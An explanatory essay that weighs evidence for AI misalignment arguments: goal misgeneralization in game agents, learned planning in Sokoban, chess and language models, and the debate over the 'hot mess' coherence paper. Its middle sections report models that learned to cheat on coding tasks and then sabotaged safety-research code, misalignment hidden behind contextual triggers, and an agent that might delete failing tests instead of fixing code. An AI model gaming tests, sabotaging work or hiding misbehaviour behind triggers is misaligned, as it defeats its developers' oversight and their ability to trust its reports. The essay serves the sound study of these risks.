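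Shuffling a system's goals may also produce goals that the system could not easily have had. Thorstad values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Someone with those values swapped could exist, but Thorstad did not come close to being that person. Adding blackmail and murder to the list of actions increases the number of possible bad goals without making any of them more likely. The same could be true of a system that learned its values from reasonably good training.

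Thorstad expects broad training to narrow the ways in which goals can misgeneralize. He asked GPT-4o, which he says is far from the best model, whether it would gather keys and ignore the chests, and it explained why that would be a mistake. It also refused to give everyone tumours as a way to cure cancer sooner. These answers are decent evidence that language models understand what people want and act on it in conversation. They are weaker evidence about a system with real power because, as Shah argued about manipulation, understanding a concept doesn't determine how a system will use it.

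### A case that doesn't rely on goals

Another critic shared Shah's doubts about objectives but thought a different argument could support a very high probability of disaster. People usually make a technology safe by building it, seeing what goes wrong and fixing it. The critic thought that if this process fails for alignment in particular, very powerful systems will reshape the world while people have little ability to steer them, and disaster will be the default.

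Shah replied that this argument was outside the scope of his own, because it doesn't depend on how AI systems generalize. He said the same of the argument that many interacting systems could push the world into an effectively random state. A full estimate of the risk would have to consider both arguments.

The argument avoids the dilemma if trial and error would fail because the damage is too gradual for people to notice or too profitable for them to stop. In that case, nobody has to predict how AI systems will act in a situation they have never faced, and the relevant evidence is more about institutions than neural networks. But if trial and error would fail because systems behave well until people can no longer correct them, that prediction is necessary and the dilemma still applies.

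## How often do models learn the wrong goal, and do they contain learned search?

In the worked example, the wrong-goal premise had a probability of 50% and the search premise had 10%, so dropping search added 40 percentage points. The actual gain depends on how often capable models learn wrong goals and how many of those models also contain learned search. If nearly all of them do, the weaker premise covers few additional cases.

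### Wrong goals in games

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2022) provided the first experimental demonstrations of models learning the wrong goal. In the platform game CoinRun, an agent starts at the left of a level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin, which earns a reward of 10. During training, the coin was always at the far right, next to a wall. When the researchers put it in random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran on to the end of the level, as skilfully as before.

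The researchers then trained more agents with the coin placed randomly in some levels. Doing this in just 2% of levels made the agents much better at going for the coin, and doing it more often helped further. In a maze game where the goal was a piece of cheese, they varied the cheese's position within a region around the top right corner. The agent kept using location as a guide until the region was quite large. Placing the object anywhere in a few levels may therefore work better than moving it slightly in many, although the two results come from different games.

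It is hard to say exactly which goal the CoinRun agent learned, because its actions fit "move right" but its estimates of future reward fit "get to the wall". One part of the agent chose actions, and another part estimated how much reward was still to come. The estimates were highest just before the end wall, whether or not a coin was there. When the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there. An agent that searched for states with high estimates would have stopped at the wall, so this looks like a wrong goal without a learned optimizer. Langosco and colleagues also say that their work doesn't demonstrate mesa-optimization.

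They also built Barnett's Chests and Keys game, with twice as many chests as keys in training and twice as many keys as chests in testing. In testing, the agents went out of their way to collect every key before opening the last chest. Sometimes an agent spent the rest of the game trying to pick up the pictures of keys in its inventory, which was shown in the corner of the screen.

In Monster Gridworld, an experiment by Shah and colleagues, an agent gains a point for each apple it eats and loses one whenever a monster catches it. Shields earn nothing, but a shield destroys the next monster that hits the agent. The researchers trained one agent on 25-step episodes, when monsters are almost always around and shields are useful, and then let it play for 200 steps. It often destroyed all the monsters but then kept collecting shields, and it ate fewer apples than an agent trained on 200-step episodes.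 The feedback in training was correct, since shields never earned points. An agent trained on 100-step episodes had seen boards without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like the one trained on 200-step episodes.

This evidence doesn't give a failure rate. Shah and colleagues caution that they designed many of their examples to show the failure, so the examples reveal little about how likely it is in practice. They found the agent that followed the anti-expert "in the wild", but one such case doesn't give a rate either. They suggest it would be better to vary the features that never change during training, one at a time, and count how many of the changes produce a wrong goal.

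### A more systematic test

Brown and Young (2026), in *Understanding Goal Generalisation in Sequential Reinforcement Learning*, came closer to this. They trained 108 agents to reach an object of a particular colour and shape in a small maze. Twelve agents learned one goal, and the other 96 learned one goal and then a second. They then tested each agent on 276 pairs of objects, including colours and shapes that were new to it, and recorded which object it reached first.

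Training didn't determine how the agents should choose between two unfamiliar objects, but their choices were fairly orderly. The researchers gave each object a score and set the probability of choosing A over B at 1 ÷ (1 + e^−d), where d is A's score minus B's. A 1-point lead gives A a 73% chance of being chosen. The scores correctly predicted the more popular object in about 90% of held-out pairs. These agents learned goals that carried over to new situations, at least in the sense of stable preferences.

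It is harder to predict from the training task which goal will carry over. These agents usually relied more on shape than on colour. But an agent that Langosco and colleagues had trained to find a yellow line relied on colour, choosing a yellow gem over a red line 89% of the time. Both groups trained their agents in mazes with the same learning algorithm.

Earlier goals also persisted through later training. Brown and Young explain this with a model in which each feature has a weight and an object's score is the sum of its features' weights. Training raises the weights of the goal's features until the goal's score reaches a fixed level. Suppose that level is 4 and all features are equally easy to learn. An agent trained only to reach a red cross ends up with 2 for red and 2 for cross. An agent trained first on a red diamond starts the second stage with 2 for red and 2 for diamond, so the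 red cross already scores 2. Training splits the remaining 2 points evenly between red and cross, which leaves red at 3, cross at 1 and diamond at 2. The red diamond now scores 5 and the red cross 4. In this simplified version, the agent would choose the red diamond 73% of the time, although its latest training rewarded only the red cross.

The full model also allows some features to be easier to learn than others. After the researchers fitted it to agents trained in one stage, it predicted the preferences of agents trained in two. But a version that ignored the order of the stages did almost as well, so order explains only a small part of the differences. The experiment used one kind of network, and each agent came from a single training run. The results are relevant to language models mainly because they also go through several stages of training, and an early stage might leave tendencies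 that a later one doesn't remove.

Developers can make wrong goals less common. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) reports that choosing training environments adversarially helps, because it exposes the agent to situations where the proxy and the intended goal lead to different results. But Shah and colleagues point out that developers have to anticipate which kinds of variety will matter, and often fail to do so even in image classification.

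### Language models and faulty feedback

Language models provide more worrying examples, but it is often unclear whether their training feedback was correct. Shah and colleagues discuss InstructGPT, an early language model that OpenAI trained to be helpful, truthful and harmless. When asked how to steal from a grocery store, it gave detailed advice. The model may have learned to be informative from innocent questions and then done the same with a harmful one, which would be goal misgeneralization. But during training, OpenAI told the people rating its answers to put helpfulness first, so they might have rewarded the shoplifting advice too. One of InstructGPT's developers guessed that the ratings on such questions were noisy, so it remains unclear whether this was goal misgeneralization.

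In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Betley and colleagues fine-tuned language models on examples of an assistant writing insecure code without warning the user. The models then sometimes gave malicious or dangerous answers to questions unrelated to programming. This didn't happen when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, so the effect depended on the apparent intent behind the code and not just the code itself.

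In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025) found a similar spread in more realistic training. They gave a model documents about ways to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reinforcement learning in coding environments Anthropic had used for its own models. Once the model learned to cheat, it also began to misbehave in ways that earned no reward, including sabotaging code for safety research. Telling the model during training that cheating was acceptable greatly reduced this other misbehavior, even though the model still cheated.

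Dubiński and colleagues (2026) report in *Conditional Misalignment* that common interventions can hide this kind of misalignment behind contextual triggers. A model may therefore give few bad answers to standard test questions only because those questions lack the trigger.

| Case | Behaviour in the new setting | Was the training feedback correct? |
|---|---|---|
| CoinRun | Runs past the coin to the end of the level | Yes |
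| Monster Gridworld | Collects shields after the monsters are gone | Yes |
| InstructGPT | Gives advice on shoplifting | Unclear |
| Insecure code | Gives harmful answers on unrelated subjects | No, the examples showed harmful behaviour |
| Reward hacking | Sabotages code, among other things | No, cheating earned reward |

The last two cases fall outside the strict definition of goal misgeneralization because the feedback was faulty, but they are still relevant to the broader wrong-goal premise. Nobody rewarded the malicious answers about other subjects or the sabotage, so the models went beyond what the faulty feedback taught. If such behaviour serves a single goal, the wrong-goal premise is more likely to be true than the strict cases alone suggest, because real training often contains some faulty feedback.

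This evidence makes it very likely that some models will learn wrong goals. It doesn't show how often highly capable models will, because the experimenters either set up the conditions for failure or chose training data that made failure more likely.

### Planning in Sokoban agents

Estimating the second quantity, the share of models that are learned optimizers, requires evidence from inside the networks. Hubinger and colleagues count a model as a learned optimizer only if it both searches and has an internal objective. Look-ahead alone is weaker evidence, because a network could work out the consequences of one promising move without comparing it with other moves.

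In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied an agent that plays Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes onto targets. The agent can't pull boxes, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. Its designers gave it no model of how the game works, but they built its network to run several rounds of computation before each move.

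The researchers first trained probes, which are simple classifiers that predict a particular fact from a network's internal activity. For each square, one probe predicted the direction from which the agent would next enter it, and another predicted which way the agent would next push a box off it. Both did far better than probes given only the board. Together, the two probes' predictions formed connected routes from boxes to targets. The routes grew forward from the boxes and backward from the targets, and they changed when an obvious path turned out to be blocked. The routes also became more accurate when the researchers made the agent stand still for five steps before acting.

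A probe can find information that a network never uses, so the researchers also tested what happened when they changed the plans. They built levels with a short route and a long one, then altered the network's activity to mark the short route as unused and point toward the long one. Depending on the layer they altered, the agent took the long route in 90–99% of trials, and pushed a box along a long route in 56–81%. Random changes of similar size succeeded in 4–34%. The plans therefore guided the agent's behaviour.

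*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* (Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) explains much of the mechanism in a network of the same design. Some parts of the network's memory hold the planned direction for each square. Its learned weights extend a path one square at a time. When a path reaches an obstacle, negative values spread back along it, erasing the last steps and letting another path form. If two paths compete, the stronger one suppresses the other. Erasing the stored contents of the 59 parts that hold plans lowered the share of levels solved by 57.6%, while erasing those of the other 37 parts lowered it by 10.5%.

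This is close to search in the 2019 sense, because the network compares paths and keeps the better one. Taufeeque and colleagues call it a mesa-optimizer and regard the values along the paths as a learned value function. But these values omit part of the reward. The agent lost 0.1 points per step in training, yet the values ignore the length of the path. The agent still tends to take shorter paths, because they connect a box to a target sooner. Its preference for short paths is part of how the search runs, and someone who examined only the values would miss it.

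The Sokoban agent shows that training can produce a learned optimizer, at least on a generous reading of "objective". But its goal was essentially right, so it isn't an example of the search premise. Sokoban also rewards planning unusually strongly, and the network's layout matches the game's grid. Bush and colleagues found signs of planning in a different kind of network and in a version of Pac-Man, but they consider it an open question whether a generic agent would learn to plan in a generic environment.

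### Look-ahead in a chess network

Chess programs usually combine a neural network with a separate search procedure that people wrote. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) removed that procedure from Leela Chess Zero, the strongest neural chess program, and studied the network alone, which picks a move in a single pass. The paper used 22,500 puzzles that the network solved and a weaker version couldn't, because simple rules of thumb were unlikely to solve them.

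The network handles each square of the board separately, so the researchers could replace its activity at one square with its activity there on a slightly different board. The square where the player's next move would land, after the opponent's reply, was unusually important. Replacing the activity at that square in one of the later layers typically had an effect as large as cutting the probability of the correct move from 50% to 13%. The researchers also found a component that carries information from that square back to the square of the immediate move. A probe could identify the later move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% in an untrained network.

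So the network looks ahead, but Jenner and colleagues did not test whether it compares different lines of play. *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks* (Cruz, 2025) found some evidence that it does. In puzzles with two good continuations, interfering with the squares used in one often made the network switch to the other. Cruz also found traces of moves up to the seventh in the sequence, counting both players' moves, though the seventh was hard to read.

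A network may look ahead correctly and still not act on the result. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) read off the move the same network would make if it stopped after each layer. In 8,648 puzzles, the middle layers found the winning move, but the later layers replaced it, usually with a quieter and safer one. Look-ahead was working normally in these positions, and in 97% of them the network's estimate of the chance of winning was higher for the move it had dropped. When the researchers reduced the later layers' preference for safe play, the network solved 71.7% of these puzzles.

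This makes the chess network a poor example of a system that lists options and picks the one with the highest score. It is more like Barnett's hybrids, in which rules decide when to use the result of a search. Its training also especially favored look-ahead, because it learned by imitating the choices of a chess program that searches. Finding look-ahead in this network is therefore weak evidence of how common it is in others.

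### Planned words in language models

Language models write one piece of text at a time, but rhyming is easier if the writer chooses the rhyme before starting the line. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, writes rhyming poems. After a line ending in "grab it", the model wrote one ending in "rabbit", and the researchers found activity representing "rabbit" before the model began that second line. When they changed this activity, both the rhyme and the words leading up to it changed.

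Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, argue that a model plans only if it represents a future word that it then writes, and that representation shapes the words before it. They tested this with sentences such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the model has to choose "an" because "accountant" is coming. Among the five Qwen-3 models whose internal activity they examined, only the largest, with 14 billion parameters, reliably chose "an". Removing its activity for the planned word made the correct choice less likely, and boosting such activity in smaller models that had failed helped them choose correctly.

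Longer plans were rarer. When the researchers changed the planned rhyme in a couplet, the larger models switched to the new rhyme about 40% of the time. But the rest of the line didn't lead up to the new rhyme any better than the original line did. So the models often represented an ending in advance without choosing the earlier words to fit it.

Other studies disagree about how widespread such planning is. Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, could read the coming rhyme from the end of the first line in Qwen, Gemma and Llama models, and more easily in larger ones. Only Gemma-3-27B relied on that information, while the others kept referring back to the word they had to rhyme with. *What's the plan?* (2026) reports some planning even in the smallest models it covers, though weaker. Part of the disagreement may come from where in the text each group looked, since models can store a plan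 at different positions.

None of these experiments identifies an explicit objective that the model carries from one task to another. A planned rhyme affects one line, and the need to rhyme comes from the prompt. The models in the open studies are also small, so their weak planning isn't good evidence that the most capable systems plan weakly. Hanna and Ameisen found that planning increased with size, and they suggest that reinforcement learning may encourage it further, because the model has to continue from its own earlier choices. Taufeeque and colleagues consider it unresolved whether modern AI agents internally optimize a goal.

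### Planning in written reasoning

Before acting, many AI agents now write out several options, consider what each would lead to and choose one. This is search by any ordinary standard, and it is visible in the text without probing the model's internals. It is harder to determine where the objective comes from.

Suppose a user asks an agent to cut a company's computing costs. The agent lists ways to do this and picks the one that saves the most. If the next user asks for faster service instead, the agent searches for ways to do that. The learning algorithm produced the ability to search, but the users supplied the goals. In the 2019 argument, by contrast, the danger comes from an objective that the learning algorithm put into the network.

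Such an agent can still have learned the wrong goal. Asked to make a program pass its tests, it might consider repairing the program or deleting the tests that fail. The prompt doesn't rank these options, so the choice depends partly on tendencies the model acquired in training. Those tendencies might work like a fixed rule or like a hidden objective, and one transcript isn't enough to tell which. A more informative test would change the user's goal many times and check what the agent keeps pursuing, especially against instructions.

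The written reasoning may also leave out what determined the model's answer. Lindsey and colleagues studied cases in which the steps a model wrote down didn't faithfully describe how it reached its answer. Visible search is therefore strong evidence that a system can plan, but much weaker evidence about its ultimate goal.

### How much probability is left to gain?

Let s be the chance that a misaligned learned optimizer arises, given that some model competently pursues a wrong goal. Then dropping the search assumption adds

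P(A) = P(G) × (1 − s)

If P(G) stays at 50%, as in the worked example, the gain depends entirely on s:

| s | Search premise, P(O) | Added by dropping search, P(A) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 40% |
| 50% | 25% | 25% |
| 90% | 45% | 5% |

The number of systems matters too, because a single misaligned learned optimizer is enough to make the search premise true. Suppose ten models have wrong goals and each has an independent 20% chance of being a learned optimizer. The chance that none is a learned optimizer is 0.8¹⁰, or about 11%, so dropping the search premise adds about 5 percentage points instead of 40. But models that share a design and training method are unlikely to be independent. If all ten work the same way, the gain goes back to 40 points.

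Current evidence can't determine s, partly because the answer depends on what counts as a learned optimizer. Estimates of s for capable systems will be high if every agent that plans in writing counts, but much lower if a system must have an explicitly represented learned objective that controls its behaviour, since even the chess network might not meet that requirement. But the more often capable models turn out to be learned optimizers, the less probability an argument gains by dropping the assumption that they are.

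## Do current models fail coherently?

A wrong goal does more harm when a system pursues it consistently. People who argue that AI could cause a catastrophe often assume that AI systems will become more consistent as they become more capable.

Sohl-Dickstein (2023), a machine-learning researcher, doubted that agents become more coherent as they become more intelligent. He proposed that their behaviour tends to become less coherent, and called this the hot mess theory. People are apparently the smartest creatures on Earth, yet they pursue conflicting goals, change their minds and sabotage their own plans. The language models of 2023 also rarely seemed to have a clear goal of their own when they did something unexpected. Their mistakes were poorly conceived, and could change with the wording of the prompt or the random seed.

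If more capable AI stays incoherent, Sohl-Dickstein expects its failures to be more like industrial accidents or misinformation than a takeover. They should also be less surprising, because an incoherent system misbehaves at every stage of its development, whereas a coherent one might cooperate until its goal conflicts with people's interests.

### The survey behind the theory

Sohl-Dickstein tested the idea by asking fellow scientists for their judgements. Four of them listed 60 entities, including AI models, non-human organisms, well-known people and institutions. Five people ranked all 60 by intelligence, and six others ranked them by coherence. Sohl-Dickstein defined coherence as how well a single fixed goal explains an entity's behaviour, and how far the entity avoids undermining itself. He didn't tell anyone the hypothesis. Among living creatures, among organizations and among AI models,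 the entities ranked as more intelligent tended to rank lower for coherence.

The raters mostly agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may not all have been ranking the same thing. Sohl-Dickstein calls the survey a pilot and says the result could also arise because people understand less of what a smart animal is doing. A crow might then look less coherent than a sea anemone even if it isn't.

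Commenters on the forum version of *The hot mess theory of AI misalignment* offered further explanations. One thought that raters were treating simple things as coherent. An oak tree's behaviour is easy to describe, but the tree doesn't pursue goals very well. If it were in a box with a lever that dispensed water, it wouldn't pull the lever when it needed water. The same commenter suspected that the list of organizations was misleading. Organizations that are neither clever nor well run seldom become well known, so a list of well-known ones will include many that are strong in one respect and weak in the other. This makes the two qualities look opposed even if they are unrelated among organizations in general.

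A more basic objection was that a system can be dangerous without being very coherent. One commenter gave the example of people, who kill amoebas when they clean their kitchens even though amoebas are more coherent than people. The commenter argued that a decline in coherence is reassuring only if it is fast enough to outweigh the growth in power, and nobody had shown that it is.

Sohl-Dickstein's essay allows for this by treating a system's effective capability as roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction that it applies coherently. A system with 10 units of capability that applies 80% of them coherently has an effective capability of 8. One with 100 units that applies only 30% of them coherently has 30, so it is less coherent but nearly four times as effective. Another commenter pointed out that companies select for effective capability because customers want AI that gets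 things done. Very incoherent systems would struggle to take over the world, but they would also be hard to sell.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, replaced the raters' opinions with measurements of AI models. (Sohl-Dickstein is a co-author, and the research came out of a fellowship programme at Anthropic.) They gave a model the same task many times and split its error into two parts. Bias is the distance between the model's average answer and the correct one. Variance is how much the individual answers scatter around that average. For errors measured as squared distances,

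Error = Bias² + Variance

Error-incoherence = Variance ÷ Error

Error-incoherence is 0 if the model makes the same mistake every time, and 1 if its answers vary but are right on average.

Consider a question with four options, of which A is correct. Write each answer as four numbers, with a 1 for the option the model chose and 0 for the rest. A correct answer then has an error of 0, and any wrong answer has an error of 1² + 1² = 2. Here are four possible sets of 30 answers:

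| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 B | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0% |
| 15 A, 15 B | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 50% |
| 27 A, 3 B | 0.02 | 0.18 | 0.2 | 90% |
| 27 A, 1 each of B, C and D | 0.013 | 0.187 | 0.2 | 93% |

With 15 A answers and 15 B answers, the average answer is 0.5 for A and 0.5 for B. Its squared distance from the correct answer is 0.5² + 0.5² = 0.5, and each individual answer's squared distance from the average is also 0.5.

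The model that answers B three times in 30 always makes the same mistake, yet 90% of its error counts as variance. When all of a model's wrong answers are the same, its error-incoherence equals its success rate. Spreading this model's mistakes over all three wrong options would raise the figure only to 93%. For a model that is usually right, error-incoherence is therefore very weak evidence about whether its rare failures resemble one another.

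Hägele and colleagues mainly used a logarithmic measure of error and asked the leading models to give a probability for each option, but they found the same overall pattern with squared distances. In the summer of 2025, they tested Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and Alibaba's Qwen3 family. Companies have since released much more capable models.

The tasks included multiple-choice questions from GPQA (graduate-level science) and MMLU (a wide range of subjects), 500 software repairs from the SWE-bench benchmark, and questions about the model's own attitudes, such as whether it would accept being disconnected. The researchers collected at least 30 samples for each question. For the science questions, they used ten different sets of worked examples in the prompt and took three answers with each, so the variance reflects both the prompt and chance. For the software repairs, they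 recorded which automatic tests passed in each of 30 runs.

### Longer reasoning and more varied errors

Errors became more incoherent as models reasoned for longer or took more actions. This was the study's most robust finding, and it held for every model and type of task tested. In an extreme example that the researchers chose for its high variance, Sonnet 4 switched between two answers almost every time they asked it a question about being disconnected.

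Harder questions usually take more reasoning, so difficulty might explain the pattern. To control for this, the researchers split the attempts at each question into those longer than the median and those shorter. The two groups were about equally accurate, but the longer attempts had much higher error-incoherence.

One critic accepted that longer attempts end in more varied answers, but thought this comparison still doesn't show that long reasoning makes models less consistent. For many questions, a short argument can make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long one can do so for several. Answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the question, whatever the model was like.

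A further result supports caution about the cause. When Hägele and colleagues used a setting that lets a model reason for longer, accuracy improved and error-incoherence fell slightly for every model except Sonnet 4. If length itself scattered the errors, this setting should have made things worse. A long attempt may instead be a sign that the model is already unsure. (The researchers suspect that a larger budget helps models to backtrack and correct errors, which could mask a harmful effect of length.)

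Another reader suggested that models sometimes lose track of important instructions they read much earlier. Repeating the instructions just before a decision would test this. If the model then acted correctly, the failure would have come from forgetting rather than from a different goal. That would be reassuring about the model's goals, but an agent that forgets a warning can still cause damage, for example by deleting the wrong database.

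### The disputed effect of size

The effect of model size varied between experiments. The researchers grouped MMLU questions by how much reasoning a reference model used on them, then compared Qwen3 models of different sizes. As models grew, their errors became less incoherent on the easier groups but more incoherent on the hardest group, because bias fell faster than variance there. The larger models still did better on the hardest questions, since both bias and variance fell.

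In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* (2026), the LessWrong writer RobertM accused the researchers of selective emphasis. Their abstract highlights settings where larger models are more incoherent, but RobertM thought most of the results on model size showed the opposite or no change. For example, as Google's Gemma 3 models got larger, their errors became more coherent on four of the five groups of MMLU questions and only slightly less coherent on the hardest group. RobertM first claimed that coherence rose with size in "almost every experiment", but weakened the claim after a commenter, David Johnston, pointed out several mixed results.

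Sohl-Dickstein replied that the count depends on how one weighs the experiments. In his view, two of the three settings showed a clear link between intelligence and incoherence, and only the language models gave mixed results. But those two settings were the 2023 survey and an experiment with very small networks. For real language models, the fairest reading is his more modest conclusion that greater size doesn't reliably make the remaining errors more consistent, though it doesn't reliably make them less consistent either.

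#### A network trained to imitate an optimizer

The small networks came from an experiment closely related to the idea of a learned optimizer. The researchers wrote a simple program that moves step by step toward the lowest point of a bowl-shaped function of four variables. They recorded 20,000 runs of the program and trained transformers, the type of network behind language models, to predict each next step. The networks had between about 47,000 and 5 million parameters. The researchers then used each network to generate new runs of 2,048 steps from thousands of starting points, feeding each predicted step back in as input.

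Larger networks followed the correct path for longer before drifting from it. Their bias also fell much faster than their variance. Hägele and colleagues take this to mean that the networks learned the right objective before they learned to pursue it reliably. If very capable models are similar, their failures should look more like mistakes in pursuing the right objective than like competent pursuit of a wrong one.

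RobertM objected that the small networks were biased because they lacked ability. They got stuck partway to the target, which is different from being able to reach it but heading somewhere else. Sohl-Dickstein answered that he expected measurements of how errors change with scale to predict superintelligent systems better than thought experiments would. Johnston thought the result was some evidence that networks learn the right target first, though how strong was an open question.

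The experiment seems weak as evidence about wrong goals. Every path in the training data led to the same lowest point, and the test used the same function, so the networks had no rival goal to learn. The CoinRun agent, by contrast, could do well in training just by heading for the end of the level. The networks also chose their steps without randomness, so the variance came from different starting points, not from repeated tries at one task.

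### Combining answers and correcting the objective

Averaging several answers makes a model more consistent. Hägele and colleagues collected 320 answers from o4-mini to each GPQA question and averaged them in groups of up to 32. Variance fell in inverse proportion to group size, as statistical theory predicts, while bias stayed the same. For the model that splits its answers evenly between A and B, averaging ten answers would cut the variance from 0.5 to 0.05 and the error-incoherence from 50% to 9%.

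An AI system's consistency therefore depends partly on how people use the model. A company can ask a model for ten forecasts and average them, but an agent can't average emails or take them back once it has sent them. The researchers expect errors to accumulate when actions are irreversible, although other ways of checking and correcting work might have an effect similar to averaging.

Averaging does not correct a faulty objective. Hägele and colleagues divide bias into two parts. The first is the gap between what the model does and what training rewards, and the second is the gap between what training rewards and what the designers want. They chose tasks with clear correct answers, so they believe the rewards matched their intentions. They worry that where rewards and intentions differ, faulty objectives could come to account for most of the error as models improve.

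Suppose, as a simplified example, that random variation contributes 60 units of a model's error, failure to learn the training objective contributes 30, and a fault in that objective contributes 10. If better training cuts the first two by 90%, to 6 and 3, the faulty objective still contributes 10, so its share of the total error rises from 10% to 53%. The model would then be much more accurate by the standard of its training, and much more consistent in doing something its designers didn't want.

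For this reason, the paper recommends relatively more research on reward hacking and badly specified goals. This supports only part of the argument for worrying less about coherent misalignment. Sohl-Dickstein's reassurance doesn't cover models that people directly trained toward a harmful goal. Real training also often contains faulty feedback, which can spread misbehaviour to unrelated tasks too.

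### Is it really coherence?

RobertM's main complaint was about the word "incoherence". In ordinary English, an incoherent agent is muddled and ineffective, but the paper's measure is only the share of a model's error that comes from variance. RobertM imagined a model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001, which makes almost no errors but scores as highly incoherent because more than 99.9% of its error is variance. Conversely, a broken model that gives the same answer to every question has perfectly coherent errors. RobertM saw no reason to be reassured by the nearly perfect model's high score.

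Sohl-Dickstein accepted the point about the broken model but thought the nearly perfect one was much better off than a model with the same amount of bias. If the nearly perfect model pursued a goal it wasn't trained to pursue, that goal would probably differ between copies and change over time, so the copies would be less likely to work toward the same bad outcome.

The measurements support the claim about copies better than the claim about time, because they compare the results of separate attempts rather than the consistency of decisions within one attempt. Suppose an agent runs a company's accounts for a month, hiding losses throughout one run and diverting money throughout another. The difference between the runs adds variance, even though the agent consistently pursues a bad end in each. Johnston partly answered this by arguing that an agent that settles on a goal at random needs to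 remember its choice, and may choose differently tomorrow if it loses that information. Such an agent is therefore unstable unless it keeps records of its plans or the situation keeps leading it back to the same goal.

Varied behaviour can also be deliberate. A good poker player bluffs unpredictably because opponents could exploit a fixed pattern. Another commenter pointed out that a measure based on variation between tries could treat such a player as incoherent, even one playing skilfully to win. Multiple-choice questions avoid this problem because each has one correct answer and there is nothing to gain by varying it, but many real-world tasks aren't like that.

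RobertM also rejected a theoretical argument in the paper. Hägele and colleagues observe that only a tiny fraction of all possible systems that change over time optimize a fixed objective, so developers shouldn't expect to get one without considerable effort. RobertM quoted Claude's reply that the same is true of systems that produce grammatical English, and training produces those anyway. Sohl-Dickstein said that this was his point, since almost every useful property takes work. RobertM thought that AI companies were already doing that work by training systems to solve hard problems over long periods. Sohl-Dickstein said that they are working to reduce total error and have put no meaningful effort into changing how much of it is bias and how much is variance.

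Both can be right, because a model that pursues long tasks successfully has become better at keeping to a goal, even if its remaining failures are scattered. In the earlier example, when a model improves from 15 correct answers in 30 to 27, its variance falls from 0.5 to 0.18, but its error-incoherence rises from 50% to 90% because its bias falls even faster.

#### What the researchers changed

One of the paper's authors replied to RobertM that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be a more precise name for what they had measured. The author listed two other kinds of coherence they hadn't studied: how few errors a model makes, and whether the errors within a single transcript are related. The author also agreed that some of the writing overstated the implications for alignment, especially for superintelligence. Sohl-Dickstein apologized for the accompanying blog post, which the team had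 written much more hastily than the paper.

The revised blog post refers to incoherence in errors throughout its main claims. It calls the relationship between incoherence and intelligence "inconsistent", describes the results as "a piece of evidence" about future failures, and adds that the method can't confidently measure open-ended goals or hidden objectives. The revised paper now uses the term "error-incoherence" in its abstract and many other places.

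The revisions to the paper mostly change its terminology. The abstract still emphasizes the settings in which larger models are more incoherent, and still predicts that AI will sometimes cause industrial accidents but be less likely to pursue a misaligned goal consistently. Johnston, who defended the research against several of RobertM's criticisms, thought it would be well calibrated to call it "extremely weak evidence" that much more capable AI will be more prone to confusion than to scheming. He counted it as evidence at all because a system with excellent general abilities and a wrong goal should know the best way to pursue that goal, and so should fail in the same way each time. If ability hadn't outrun alignment, one would expect scattered failures. This inference is sensible, but it applies best to models that have both the ability and the opportunity to act on a wrong goal during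 the test.

### Preferences that fit a single ranking

Other evidence suggests that some kinds of consistency do increase with scale. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between pairs of outcomes described in words and checked whether their choices fitted a single ranking. If a model prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X, no ranking can fit. Larger and more capable models had fewer of these cycles, and a single set of scores for the outcomes predicted their choices better.

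This is consistent with the finding that errors vary between tries. The researchers combined repeated answers to estimate how often a model preferred each outcome, which removes much of the variation that Hägele and colleagues measured. A model that chooses X over Y in 60% of tries has a stable tendency to prefer X, and its preferences could fit a ranking perfectly even if its individual decisions were hard to predict.

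The main objection to the method is that it forces a choice. A model with no settled preference between two outcomes still has to pick one, and small details of the question may decide which. Asking in both orders helps, but averaging the results can hide a bias toward one position. A model that always picks the first option will appear exactly indifferent, though it may not have compared the outcomes at all.

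Even a robust ranking might not guide what a model does. Human writing contains much about which outcomes people prefer, so a model that understands it better could give more orderly answers without pursuing any of those outcomes. The results are good evidence that capable models can express consistent preferences. They would be evidence of a goal only if the same preferences also predicted how the models act in tasks where nobody asks about preferences.

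### Longer tasks

Completing a long task requires a more practical kind of coherence. METR, an organization that evaluates AI models, measures this by a model's time horizon, the time skilled humans need for tasks that the model completes half the time. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (Kwa, West et al., 2025) found that the longest horizon of any model had doubled about every seven months since 2019 and had reached about an hour.

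Models can't complete long tasks if their mistakes accumulate uncorrected. Suppose a task has 100 steps and one uncorrected mistake ruins it. To succeed half the time, a model must avoid such a mistake at each step with a probability of about 99.3%, or about 99.93% if the task has 1,000 steps. It can do this by making fewer mistakes or by correcting them, and either way, it keeps to the purpose of the task for longer.

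This makes the hot mess theory less reassuring. At any level of technology, a model's errors may be more scattered on longer tasks, but the task length at which models start to fail has been increasing quickly. A task that models fail incoherently one year may be routine a year or two later. However, people set METR's tasks, which have checkable answers, so success shows that a model can pursue a goal for a long time, not that it has a goal of its own.

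### Errors that line up

Measurements of one model at a time also don't show whether different models fail together. Hägele and colleagues cite research in which larger models tended to make the same errors, even when different companies had built them. Other work they cite found that this similarity makes it less effective to have one model check another's work.

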